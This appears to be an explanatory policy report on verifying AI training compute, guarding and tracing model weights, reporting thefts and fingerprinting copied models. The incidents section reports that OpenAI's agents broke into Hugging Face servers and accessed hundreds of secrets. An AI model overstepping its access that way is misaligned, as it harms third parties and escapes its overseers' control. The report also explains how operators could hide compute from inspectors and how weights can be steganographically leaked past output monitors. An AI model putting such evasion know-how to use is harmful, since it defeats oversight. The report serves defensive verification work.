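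Fine-tuning compute is the easiest to calculate because the same formula applies. Training the 200-billion-parameter model on another billion tokens adds 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, a ten-thousandth of the original total.

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers and then learns from the ones that score well. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and learning from it takes about six. Suppose a model with 200 billion parameters generates 5 trillion tokens and learns from a tenth of them. Generating the tokens takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP, and learning takes 6 × 10^23. A developer that applied the formula only to the tokens the model learned from would report less than a quarter of the total.

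Synthetic data, which one model generates to train another, raises the same problem. A developer that bought the data or paid to query another company's model may not know how much compute was used to generate it. Casper and colleagues would accept a reasonable estimate based on the market price of compute. They would also set separate thresholds for cost and compute, because a developer can replace synthetic data with human writing, which costs more but uses no compute.

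Distillation trains a model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. Counting only the final training run omits the compute used to train the teacher, which may be far greater. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-V3, which learned partly from DeepSeek-R1. The widely quoted $6 million budget for V3 excludes the compute used to train R1.

The appendix of *Keep the Future Human* (2023) has an even broader definition. It counts every computation whose result could have affected the model's output, including the training of any earlier models, and stops only where a person has significantly changed the material. This would close the distillation loophole, but the total would be almost impossible to calculate, because ordinary web pages now contain text written by AI models whose training compute is often secret.

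Casper and colleagues stop much earlier by leaving out resources that anyone can get for free. They suggest still counting anything the developer itself released shortly beforehand, such as within six months, so that it can't publish a half-trained model and then count from zero. They also treat companies in a formal partnership as one developer, which would cover many attempts to split a run between two firms.

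These rules are meant to determine whether a law covers a model. An investigator checking a data centre's chips needs a total that includes exempt work, because that work uses chip time too.

| Work | Counts towards the model's total, under the rules of Casper and colleagues | Counts as work done by the developer's chips |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run and fine-tuning | Yes | Yes |
| Recomputed values and abandoned versions | Yes | Yes |
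| Synthetic data made in-house | Yes | Yes |
| Paid queries to another company's model | Yes, as an estimate | No, the other company's chips did the work |
| Someone else's free, open model | No | No |
| Work done only to reduce risks to society | The developer may leave it out | Yes |

An itemised account would serve both purposes, because an investigator could add the exempt work back in. Casper and colleagues want the account to list each activity with its purpose, calculation and result, and to give reasons for any estimate or exemption.

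### From chip thresholds to training thresholds

BIS's rule on remote access applies above 12 million TPP, or about 758 H100s. At 40% utilisation, 758 H100s perform 3 × 10^17 FLOP a second, so they would take 386 days to reach 10^25 FLOP and over ten years to reach 10^26. A tenant can therefore rent enough chips to trigger the BIS rule and train for a year without reaching any of the thresholds for reporting a model. During that year, the data centre's customer file may be the best record an investigator can get.

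These figures assume 16-bit numbers. An H100 performs about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so the same cluster could reach 10^25 FLOP in about six and a half months. The H100's TPP would stay the same, because TPP is the rate multiplied by the bit length. An 8-bit operation counts the same as a 16-bit one toward the training thresholds.

The number format can decide whether a developer's account is believable. Suppose a company owns 758 H100s and releases the 200-billion-parameter model six months after installing them. If the chips had used 16-bit numbers and run continuously at their peak rate, they would have performed 1.18 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly less than the model required, so the company must have used other chips as well. With 8-bit numbers, its own chips could have done the work at 51% utilisation, which is high but possible. The investigator needs to establish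 which format the company used before accusing it of hiding hardware.

### Compute accounting

A cloud company can estimate how much computing a customer has done without knowing what the customer was running. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) calls this compute accounting and points out that the customer's total is an upper limit for any single job. For example, a customer that rented 300 servers with eight H100s each for 60 days can't have performed more than 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP on 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation, the total would be 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP. Few of a cloud company's customers rent enough chips to train a leading model, so the company can use this method to find those that need a closer look.

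Baker and colleagues use the term for a fuller check of a whole data centre:

1. The operator declares all the work its chips did during a period.
2. Inspectors choose some of that work at random and verify that it happened as declared.
3. They add up the computing that all the declared work required.
4. They compare the sum with what the chips could have done.

Here is how the comparison might look for an invented site with 10,000 H100s over a year.

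| Entry | Million chip-hours |
|---|---|
| **Available (10,000 chips × 8,760 hours)** | **87.6** |
| Training run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation | 35.1 |
| Answering customers' requests | 30.0 |
| Experiments and failed runs | 9.0 |
| Idle or under repair | 6.0 |
| **Unexplained** | **7.5** |

The operator has explained 91% of the available time, but the remaining 9% is enough for 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP at the same utilisation, so the operator could have trained an unreported model above the EU's threshold. The inspectors should also question the 6 million idle hours, because they nearly equal the unexplained time and the operator has no results from them.

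Some of the declared work may have nothing to do with AI. If the operator says that its chips simulated the weather, inspectors can check this by re-running the simulation between two saved states. They could also ask the operator to move such work to ordinary processors.

### A five-point error

Chip-hours are fairly easy to check, because cloud companies bill for them and an electricity meter can show when a server is working. It is much harder to check how much computation a chip did in each hour. Baker and colleagues report that utilisation ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the type of work, the hardware and the software.

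Suppose an operator with 10,000 H100s declares a year of training at 35% utilisation, when its chips really achieved 40%. It can finish the declared work in seven-eighths of the year and use the remaining six and a half weeks for something else. The hidden compute is:

10,000 × (9.9 × 10^14) × 0.05 × (3.15 × 10^7 seconds) ≈ 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP

This exceeds the EU's threshold, even though the operator has explained every chip-hour. Inspectors would have to know utilisation to within about three percentage points to keep the hidden amount below 10^25 FLOP. Larger sites require more precise accounting, because a five-point error at a site with 100,000 H100s hides 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above the American threshold.

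Inspectors could assume that the operator did its declared work about as efficiently as anyone could. The operator would then have to justify any extra time caused by inefficiency. But an honest operator with mediocre software would also fail. If inspectors assume 45% utilization and the operator achieves 38%, it can't explain 16% of its chip-hours. Baker and colleagues suggest basing the assumption on what is achievable in practice and offering operators technical help to reach it. Offering help is reasonable for a domestic regulator, but a government may not want to make a rival's training runs more efficient.

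Another option is to estimate the operations directly from measurements of the chips. Recomputation then becomes a problem, because an operator could claim to have recomputed everything when it had stored the values. For a declared run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, the operator could pass off another 4 × 10^24 FLOP as recomputation. Inspectors could forbid recomputation, but this would make training considerably less efficient. The problem is much smaller when a finished model is answering customers' requests, because the chips don't normally recompute anything.

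### Power and network measurements

Electricity meters provide a record that doesn't depend on the operator's software. But the energy a chip uses per operation varies with the number format, the amount of data it moves, its temperature and its age. Baker and colleagues cite Meta's finding that training speed for Llama 3 varied by 1 to 2% with the time of day. Different kinds of work could also produce the same meter reading, so inspectors would still need evidence of what the chips produced.

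A few standard meters can measure a whole building, but the reading includes cooling and other equipment. Measuring each chip is more precise but might require changes to the server design.

Inspectors could also compare power use over time with the pattern the declared work should produce. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicts that this would be difficult if a government were trying to deceive the inspectors. Temporary access to the code would make it easier, because inspectors could then record the power use of work they had identified themselves.

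Inspectors can learn more about the type of work chips are doing from their network traffic. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange large updates, while chips that run a model to answer questions mainly send out text. A network tap copies a sample of the traffic between chips, servers or racks, which inspectors could search for signs of undeclared training. Operators could add taps to existing data centres, but they would want proof that the taps can't be used to steal their models. Inspectors would also want proof that nobody has tampered with the taps.

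Limiting network traffic may be simpler than interpreting it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a group of 128 chips with fast connections to one another but a very slow one to everything outside. The slow connection could carry text but not the updates for a large training run. This setup would probably require only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors wouldn't have to see any code. It suits a site whose operator claims only to serve customers, but not one that is allowed to train large models.

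None of these measurements can yet be used to settle a dispute. Baker and colleagues list suitable taps and sensors, and methods for interpreting their data, among open research problems. Nobody can say whether they would reduce the error in utilisation to three percentage points until someone tests them at a large site.

### Saved snapshots

Power readings don't show which model the chips were training. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes recording this on the chips themselves. During training, each chip holds part of the model's weights in its memory. The chip's firmware would copy that part at random times, about once every ten days, and store a hash of the copy where only the firmware can change it.

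The developer would keep the copies and a transcript of the run. The transcript consists of the settings, the training data in order, and checkpoints (complete sets of weights saved during the run). An inspector who found a hash on a chip could ask for the matching copy and the transcript of the run that produced it.

Inspectors need to find only one chip from the run. Suppose a run of about 10^25 FLOP occupies 3,800 of an operator's 100,000 chips for 30 days. A randomly chosen chip has a 3.8% chance of having taken part. If it did, the chance that it saved at least one snapshot is 1 − e^(−0.1 × 30), or 95%. Each check therefore has a 3.6% chance of success, and a little over 60 checks a month give a 90% chance of finding the run. Shavit puts the total at 771 checks a year for a run of this size and 60 a year for one about 13 times larger.

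These figures assume that the chips run at their full peak rate. At 40% utilisation, the same run would need more chips and be easier to find. The guarantee covers only runs of at least twice the legal limit, because a snapshot from before a run passes the limit isn't evidence of a violation.

Shavit presents this as a design with unsolved problems. The firmware has to find the weights in the chip's memory, and there was no reliable way for it to distinguish training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. Until it can, some chips would have to be exempt. Many chips already in use also lack the necessary security features, so an old smuggled chip might have no snapshots to find.

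### Re-running part of the training

An inspector still has to check that the transcript is genuine. Repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original, so the inspector re-runs randomly chosen segments between checkpoints and compares the results with the transcript. For a genuine segment, the results should be close but not identical, because small differences in hardware calculations add up. If the developer falsified 5% of the segments, a random sample of 20 has a 64% chance of including at least one false segment, and a sample of 60 has a 95% chance.

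In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) tested a check that uses less compute and can cover every segment. A model is usually a little better at predicting text it has just trained on than text it has never seen, so each checkpoint should do especially well on the data that the transcript lists just before it. The researchers also had the developer derive the order of the data from a hash of the whole dataset, which makes it much harder to invent a second dataset that fits the same model.

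Researchers trained a version of GPT-2, an early language model, with 124 million parameters on about 8.8 billion tokens. Using 1% of the data, they could detect invented checkpoints and training segments that had left out some of the data they were supposed to include. These checks used 1.3% of the original training compute. At that rate, checking a run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP would take about 110,000 H100-hours, or $220,000 at $2 an hour, plus the cost of any segments the inspector re-ran.

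The low-compute check couldn't detect extra data that was missing from the transcript, because an inspector can't test a model on text they don't know about. Re-running the segment revealed the extra data, even when the researchers had added only 5% from a different source. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that modest additions to a few segments could still go undetected. Such additions matter little for compute accounting because they take little computing, but a developer could use them to hide training on a small set of dangerous or stolen data.

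The method doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because the model generates its data during training and the developer can't fix the data's order in advance. This limitation is more serious than it was in 2023 because developers now rely much more on reinforcement learning.

The experiments were also tiny. By the usual formula, the GPT-2 run took about 6.5 × 10^18 FLOP, almost two million times less than the 200-billion-parameter model. The effect was clearer in larger models, but the largest that Choi and colleagues examined had only a billion parameters. The results are encouraging, but someone needs to repeat the test on a much larger run before a regulator relies on it.

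Re-running also requires the developer's data and weights, which the developer won't want to hand over. The developer and the verifier could use a small, isolated cluster that they have both secured and let only the result leave it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls such a shared facility "a tall order" for rival states. It should be easier for a regulator and a company in the same country, because the company already has to trust the regulator with other secrets.

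A genuine transcript proves that the declared run took place, but the operator may have done other work as well. Inspectors therefore still need to add up the chip-hours and check that the operator hasn't declared the same job twice. Adding up the chip-hours also makes transcripts more reliable, because a developer with little unexplained computing has less available for forging one.

### Signed hardware receipts

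A chip could sign a receipt for each job, recording the code and data used and the model produced. The chip would need secure boot, a feature that prevents it from starting with unapproved system software. Baker and colleagues report that a limited version of such receipts already exists as open-source software. Compute accounting also requires a complete set of receipts, and an operator could discard any it wanted to hide. Numbering the receipts in sequence would help, because a deleted receipt would leave a gap.

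*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes to seal each AI chip in an enclosure with a second processor that monitors what enters and leaves the chip. These processors could combine their records into a signed statement that a model took less than a certain number of FLOP to train, without revealing the exact figure. Tampering with the enclosure would erase the key used to sign the statements. Such a statement protects the developer's privacy but gives an investigator little information, so developers should also keep the detailed receipts.

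When the proposal appeared in April 2025, the technology it builds on was not ready for large training runs. Existing chips could encrypt data while processing it, but not in jobs that used several AI chips together. Nvidia had suggested that its next generation of chips would remove this limit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that engineers could probably design and test one version of the sealed enclosure in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

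Security is the bigger doubt. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities that became known in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's processor security features. Software updates can fix some flaws, but hardware flaws usually last for the life of the chip. A signed receipt would be strong evidence in an ordinary commercial investigation, but much weaker against a government that has had the chips in its laboratories for a year, unless inspectors also examined the chips for tampering.

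### Undeclared sites, shared runs and deleted logs

These methods, like all compute records, miss chips that inspectors don't know about. The larger the undeclared site, the more serious the gap. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, considers clusters with the power of fewer than eight H100s effectively undetectable. At 40% utilisation, eight H100s perform about 10^23 FLOP a year, so they would take a century to reach 10^25 FLOP.

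Small clusters are still useful for research. Scher cites an estimate that developers needed less computing than a small cluster provides to develop about half of the new methods in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. An agreement that restricts research would have to account for such clusters, but an investigator looking for a large undeclared training run can ignore them and concentrate on missing racks.

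A developer can also spread a run over several sites. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, groups of perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out a large run together. If ten sites, each with 1,000 H100s, understate their utilisation by five percentage points for a year, they hide 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP each and 1.6 × 10^25 in total. Inspectors should therefore add up the unexplained compute at all of an owner's sites before deciding that it is harmless.

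This doesn't help if the sites belong to different companies that are secretly cooperating. For international agreements, Shavit suggests sampling from all the world's chips as a single stock, which is feasible mainly for the largest runs. Snapshots would help, because those from chips that worked on the same run should trace back to the same transcript, whoever owns the chips.

Missing logs don't prove a hidden run, since disks fail and companies routinely delete old files. But an investigator can calculate how much computing could have been done during the gap. If 10,000 H100s have no logs for three weeks, the gap covers 5 million chip-hours. At 40% utilisation, the chips could have performed 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP with 16-bit numbers, which is too little for a complete run of 10^25 FLOP, though 8-bit numbers would make it enough. Electricity bills may show whether the chips were idle during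 those weeks, and customers' invoices may show who was using them.

Inspectors should count hours without logs as unexplained rather than idle, because otherwise operators would benefit from deleting logs. Baker and colleagues suggest responding to ambiguous findings in steps, starting with a request for clarification and moving to a focused investigation, a temporary pause of the cluster or a partial penalty. A copy of the logs kept outside the operator's control would help an investigator who arrives a year later more than any penalty would. Operators who don't want to hand over a copy could deposit a hash of each month's logs with an auditor, but destroyed logs couldn't be recovered from the hash.

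## Custody records and theft reports for model weights

Once a training run ends, the developer has a file of weights to guard. Counting the company's copies won't reveal a stolen copy that has left the company, because the authorised copies are all still there.

Counting the stored copies of the weights is still worthwhile, because a thief may first save a copy inside the company and send it out in parts over the following nights. The developer needs a register of authorised copies to spot the unauthorised one. Once that copy has left the company, the developer has to rely on logs of who read the file and how much data went out.

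*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the think tank RAND, recommended keeping all copies of the weights on a limited number of closely monitored systems and reducing the number of people with access. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) includes similar measures. Its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but Meta declined to sign. Signatories promise to keep a secure register of every device and location that holds an unreleased model's weights, monitor access, and encrypt the weights in storage and in transit.

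### A custody record, step by step

A custody record for weights starts when the developer saves the finished model:

1. Software computes a hash of the file.
2. The developer signs the hash with a secret key.
3. Whenever someone makes a copy, the register gains an entry with the copy's number, its location, its purpose and the people who approved it.
4. Whenever a server needs to decrypt a copy, it asks a key service for the key, and the service logs the request.
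5. The developer records which servers run the model, and from when to when.
6. When someone deletes a copy, the developer closes its entry.

#### What the hash and signature prove

SHA-256, a common hashing method, reduces a file of any size to a 256-bit number called a hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. If the hash of a file on a seized server matches that of the developer's file, the two files are identical. The match doesn't show who took the file or when, and if three partners received the same file, it doesn't show which of them leaked it.

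A thief can easily prevent a hash match by training the model for a few more minutes, rounding its weights to fewer bits or saving them in another format. But large models are usually split into many files. If the developer had hashed each file separately and a thief altered only one of 28 five-gigabyte files, the other 27 would still match.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released a tool called Model Signing in April 2025. It hashes every file in a model, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. Anyone who checks the signature can tell whether any file has been changed, removed or added. OpenSSF designed the tool mainly to protect users from tampered downloads, but it also helps an owner in a dispute. If an outside service timestamped the signature in March, a suspect can't plausibly claim that the owner copied the model from them in June.

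The tool can enter signatures in a public log, which suits published models. A developer may not want rivals to know when it finished a secret model, so it could use a private log and give an auditor access.

#### Reading the log

Here is how the log might look for an invented model with 70 billion weights, which take up 140 GB.

| Time | Event | Account or machine | Entry in the register |
|---|---|---|---|
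| 3 March, 14:02 | Final weights saved and hashed | Training job | Copy 1 |
| 5 March, 09:10 | Encrypted copy sent to a cloud host | Release team, two approvals | Copy 2 |
| 5 March, 10:35 | Key released for copy 2 | Server 118 | Deployment in Virginia |
| 9 April, 02:47 | Key released for copy 1 | An engineer's account | None |
| 9 April, 02:51 | 140 GB read | The same account | None |
| 9 to 12 April | 141 GB sent to an unknown address | The machine that read the file | None |

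The last three events don't match any entry in the register. An investigator therefore has an account, a machine, a starting time and an amount of data that matches the file's size plus a little overhead. This is strong evidence of theft, but the engineer may have sent the model to a legitimate partner and forgotten to register the copy. Someone else may have used the engineer's password, so the investigator should check door records and the engineer's laptop before accusing anyone.

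The key service's log is often more informative than the record of file copies, because a backup system may copy encrypted weights every night and those copies are useless without the key.

#### Protecting the log

An intruder with enough access to read the weights may also be able to edit the log. The developer can make this harder by immediately sending each entry to a separate system that has different administrators and doesn't allow changes to existing entries.

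Each entry can also include the hash of the entry before it. Changing the entry for 9 April would then change every later hash. An intruder who controlled the whole log could recompute them all, so the developer should deposit the latest hash with an outside auditor every day.

Logs won't record a theft if the intruder switches off logging before touching the weights. A routine entry every minute would reveal the gap and its length, but the investigator would have to use other systems to work out what happened during it.

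### Limits on outbound data

A developer can slow down a theft by limiting how much data may leave the servers that hold the weights:

minimum time to steal the file = file size ÷ permitted outbound rate

An ordinary data-centre connection of 10 gigabits a second carries 1.25 GB a second, so a thief could copy out the 140 GB file in under two minutes. If outgoing data were limited to 5 GB a day, the theft would take 28 days. A text service can operate within that limit, because a billion tokens take up only about 4 GB.

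A thief could round each weight from 16 bits to four, which would shrink the file to 35 GB. Sending that out would take a week, and the model would usually still work nearly as well. The limit also has to apply to the whole system. If each of 100 servers had its own allowance of 5 GB a day, an intruder who controlled them all could send out the full file in less than seven hours.

Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had limited outbound bandwidth and now required two people to authorise access to weights. Bandwidth limits don't stop someone from carrying weights out on a hard drive, so a developer also has to control who can attach storage to a server and what people take out of the building.

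### Weights hidden in a model's answers

A model's answers have to leave the data centre, and an intruder could hide weights in them. Hiding data in ordinary messages is called steganography. A language model usually has several plausible choices for its next token, and a random number called the seed helps determine which one it picks. An intruder who controls the server could instead choose "large" to send a 1 and "big" to send a 0. The answer would read normally, while an accomplice posing as a customer collected the hidden bits.

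*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes detecting exfiltration by repeating some of the model's work. The developer logs each question, answer and seed. A separate, trusted server re-runs a secret random sample and compares its tokens with those that customers received. Re-running is typically three to ten times as fast as producing the original answers, because the server can process a finished answer all at once.

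Even an honest server's output won't match the re-run perfectly, because small rounding differences sometimes change which token is chosen. The method therefore estimates how likely an honest server would have been to produce each token and flags the unlikely ones.

On Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion weights, the check reduced the information an intruder could hide to less than 0.5% of the traffic. Stealing a one-terabyte model from a service that sends out 1,000 GB a day would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. Rinberg and colleagues hope this would raise a developer from the third to the fourth of RAND's five security levels. They describe the third level as likely to thwart cybercrime syndicates and insiders, and the fourth as likely to thwart most standard operations by leading cyber powers.

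The paper's abstract gives a false alarm rate below 1%, but its list of contributions gives 0.01%. If the rate applies to each token, a developer that checked a million legitimate tokens a day might get up to 10,000 false alarms at the first rate and 100 at the second. The method assumes that nobody has altered the logs, that the intruder can't predict which answers the developer will check, and that the intruder has no other way to send data out.

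#### A tougher test in 2026

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tested one way of turning the 2025 method into an alarm, which was to raise it at the first token the method rated "dangerous". Against an intruder who didn't know the seeds, this missed every simulated attack and flagged every honest stream of answers.

The rule rated a token dangerous only if it was unlikely under the seed and ranked below the model's top eight choices. The intruder in the test always picked from the top choices, while rounding errors occasionally made an honest server pick a lower one. The 2025 paper hadn't specified how to combine suspicious tokens over time, so a developer could use its scores more sensibly than this rule did. Warr worked on both papers, so it is hard to dismiss the criticism as a rival group's.

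The new test combines weak evidence from many answers. Its score starts at 1, rises if suspicious mismatches appear more often than they do in honest answers, and triggers an alarm at 200. If the questions and serving software stay similar to those used to calibrate the test, the chance of it ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%. It caught every simulated attack by an intruder who didn't know the seeds, typically within 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms on the honest streams.

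An intruder who knows the seeds can choose to hide bits only where two tokens are almost tied, which looks much more like rounding error. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the new test failed to detect such an intruder within 250 answers, even at the highest rate tried, about 0.03 bits per token.

At that rate, sending the 140 GB file would take 3.7 × 10^13 tokens. A service that produces a billion tokens a day would need about a century to leak it, and one that produces 100 billion would need about a year. A 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,500 tokens, or perhaps a dozen long answers, so an intruder who had already copied the encrypted weights could get the key out very quickly. Checking answers is a useful defence against bulk theft, but the developer also has to keep its keys where the server can't read them.

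### Cloud hosts, partners and insiders

When a developer runs its model on a cloud company's servers, the evidence of a theft may be in the cloud company's logs. The developer can see requests to its own key service, but only the cloud company can see what its administrators did on the machines. The contract should therefore require the cloud company to register every copy of the weights, including backups, keep access and traffic logs for an agreed period, and hand over those logs after a suspected theft.

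The developer can also require each server to prove its identity and what software it is running, through attestation, before the key service releases a key. The developer then has a record of every machine that could decrypt the weights, including machines abroad. But a server has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and an administrator might copy them from its memory. Hardware that keeps data encrypted in memory makes this harder, but flaws have been found in such hardware, which is a reason to keep traffic logs as well.

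Insiders are difficult to detect because they have valid credentials. If engineers and automated jobs read the weights 1,000 times a day, one extra read won't stand out in the total. The developer should check every read against scheduled jobs and approved copies, and investigate any that don't match. An insider could still copy the weights during a genuine job, so investigators also need to know whether the machine sent out more data than the job required.

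### Incidents in 2025 and 2026

Few confirmed thefts of model weights have become public, but this is weak evidence that thefts are rare, because companies have little reason to announce them and may not notice them. *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters report by Alper, describes letters that Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, sent to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI in the autumn of 2026. Khanna asked the companies for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to access their weights illegally, and for details of the companies' defences.

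OpenAI and Anthropic have reported many cases of Chinese companies training their own models on the outputs of American models. This leaves traces in customer accounts and prompt logs, but logs of access to the weights would show nothing unusual, because no one copies the weights.

In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for others. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026), they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and got into OpenAI's systems, where they accessed hundreds of stored secrets. Investigators would need read and traffic logs from each machine to prove that the agents copied the weights stored there, because running code on a server does not by itself show copying. They would also have to check whether anyone later used the exposed secrets to open other systems.

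Attackers also stole model access, but not weights, from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. SC Media's *METR discloses 2 security incidents, including $600,000 model credit theft* (2026) reports that a bug on a researcher's server let attackers steal an API key, a code that lets its holder send questions to a model. They used about $600,000 worth of free credits over three weeks from March 2026. METR hadn't set a spending limit for the key, and its usual use was so heavy that the extra use didn't stand out.

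METR's second incident, in May, included attempts to gain access to frontier models through its public systems. A separate mistake had exposed unpublished test data, but METR found no evidence that attackers had exploited it. This offers some reassurance if METR was logging queries to that data at the time, but not if it wasn't, because any queries by attackers would have left no log entries.

Theft of access is evidently common. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) reports that the security company Symantec set up a decoy resembling an unprotected AI service and logged more than 127,000 outside requests. Many were scans or attempts to use stolen keys. One group sent the decoy its full instructions for an automated attack, expecting a stranger's model to carry them out. An owner can detect such use from its bills and request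 logs, but could not tell from them that someone had copied the weights by another route.

### Duties to report a theft

A developer that discovers a theft of model weights may have to report it, but the American state laws leave out thefts that injure no one. California's SB 53 counts unauthorised access to, or exfiltration of, a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. New York's final RAISE Act follows California's definition. The EU's code of practice treats the exfiltration of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach even if no one is injured.

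| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | Five days for a first report |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |
| Does theft without injury count? | Not in itself | Not in itself | Yes, if it is a serious breach |

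Suppose the developer in the earlier example discovers on 20 April 2027 that someone took its weights. If it has signed the EU code, it should send a first report by 25 April, followed by updates and a final report. These reports would give investigators a dated account of what the developer knew. The developer would not have to report the theft to California or New York unless someone had been hurt.

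The developer might never learn of an injury, because it can't see what the thief does with the model on another computer. If a victim came forward a year later, the state would receive its first report long after the most useful logs might no longer exist. California shortens its reporting deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but a developer that knows only that a file has left its systems may not conclude that there is such a risk.

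The states should drop the injury condition for theft of weights. The duty to report could apply only when logs show that someone copied a substantial part of the weights, or when the relevant logs are missing. This would answer developers who might object that they would have to report every phishing email. The risk of publicity is a weaker objection, since the states already exempt incident reports from public-records requests.

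### The export control that BIS never enforced

The United States had an export control on model weights for almost two years, but it had little practical effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) created the control in January 2025 under the classification number ECCN 4E091. It required a licence to send any country the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) estimated that this threshold was about twice the compute used to train the most advanced models of the time, so no existing model was affected.

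The control exempted openly released weights. It also exempted closed models trained with less compute than it would take to match the best open one, so it would have loosened as open models improved. A closed model based on an open one was covered only if the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the total, whichever was higher. For example, a closed model made by adding 5 × 10^25 operations to an open model trained with 2 × 10^26 would not have been covered, because a quarter of the new total is 6.25 × 10^25.

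Companies headquartered in the United States or 18 allied countries could have received weights without a licence, except at sites in China and other restricted countries. The exporter would first have had to ensure the weights would be stored at a facility with specified protections for data, computers and staff. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) explains that a cloud host training a model for certain foreign-owned customers should have asked whether they intended to export it. The answers would have given investigators a partial list of lawful copies abroad.

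BIS announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the framework, according to Morrison Foerster. The November 2026 rule, as quoted by The Vanguard USA, states that the framework "has never been enforced". The rule removed ECCN 4E091 and, according to Holland & Knight, the provision that extended that classification to certain foreign models.

The loss matters more for tracing lawful transfers than for catching thieves, because thieves don't apply for licences. The customer checks that BIS now requires, as described by the National Law Review, cover who uses a data centre's chips, not where the resulting weights go. The remaining records are mostly the developer's own logs and contracts, and the registers that signatories of the EU code keep. SB 53 also requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer, but these descriptions don't show who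 has a copy.

### Openly released weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, the custody record ends at the first download. The hosting site may log the account or network address used to download the file, but the recipient can pass the file on to anyone. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* notes that people can run such models on their own hardware, where the developer can't see how they use them.

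A report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China found that American companies widely use open Chinese models, but much of this use is hard to track. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) cites one of the report's figures, from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models. In August 2026, 60% of the tokens in its American requests went to open models, most of them Chinese. The committees warned that such billing data could greatly understate total use because it leaves out companies that run models on their own servers.

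Hashes are still useful for published models. The delivery company DoorDash told the committees that it uses them to validate model files. An investigator who finds a file on a seized server could compare its hash with the published ones to identify the exact release. Hashes wouldn't help with the model that Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, because further training changes the weights and therefore the hash.

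## Identifying copied or altered model weights

Suppose someone copies a developer's 70-billion-weight model in April, and in September an unknown company releases a model of about the same size. Comparing hashes would identify an exact copy but not an altered one, so the developer needs a comparison that works even if the weights have been changed.

If the company publishes its weights, or an investigator finds them on a seized server, the developer can compare them directly with its own. If the company only runs a chat service, the developer has to send both models the same questions and compare the answers. Comparing weights gives much stronger evidence, because two models can give similar answers without having any weights in common.

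Both comparisons usually rely on fingerprints, which are features a model already has. A watermark is a mark that the developer puts in on purpose. (Some researchers call these marks fingerprints too.)

### Comparing the weights

A developer starts training with random weights, and traces of those weights remain in the finished model. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses these traces to test whether two models have a common origin. The test's null hypothesis, the assumption it tries to disprove, is that the two models started from separate sets of random weights.

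The test looks at the order of a model's hidden units. Each layer contains thousands of these units, and each unit has its own row of weights. Their order is arbitrary, since a layer would work just as well with units 5 and 900 swapped. If two developers train their models separately, the unit in one model that most resembles unit 5 in the other could be anywhere in the layer. In a copy, it is still in position 5, because further training adjusts the units' weights without moving them. The test has four steps:

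1. Take the same layer from both models and calculate how similar each unit in one is to each unit in the other.
2. Pair up the units so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
3. Measure how well the positions of the paired units agree.
4. Calculate the p-value, which is the chance of seeing agreement at least this good if the null hypothesis is true.

The measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation:

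r = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (h × (h² − 1))

Here h is the number of units in the layer and d is the difference in position within each pair. In a toy layer of five units, units 1 to 5 in one model might pair up with units 3, 1, 5, 2 and 4 in the other. The differences are 2, 1, 2, 2 and 1, and their squares add up to 14, so r is 1 − 84/120 = 0.3.

A direct copy scores 1. With only five units, a score of 1 wouldn't prove much, because five units fall into the right order by chance once in 120 tries. But a layer of Llama 3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 14,336 units, and at that size even a correlation of 0.1 would arise by chance less than once in 10^32 tries.

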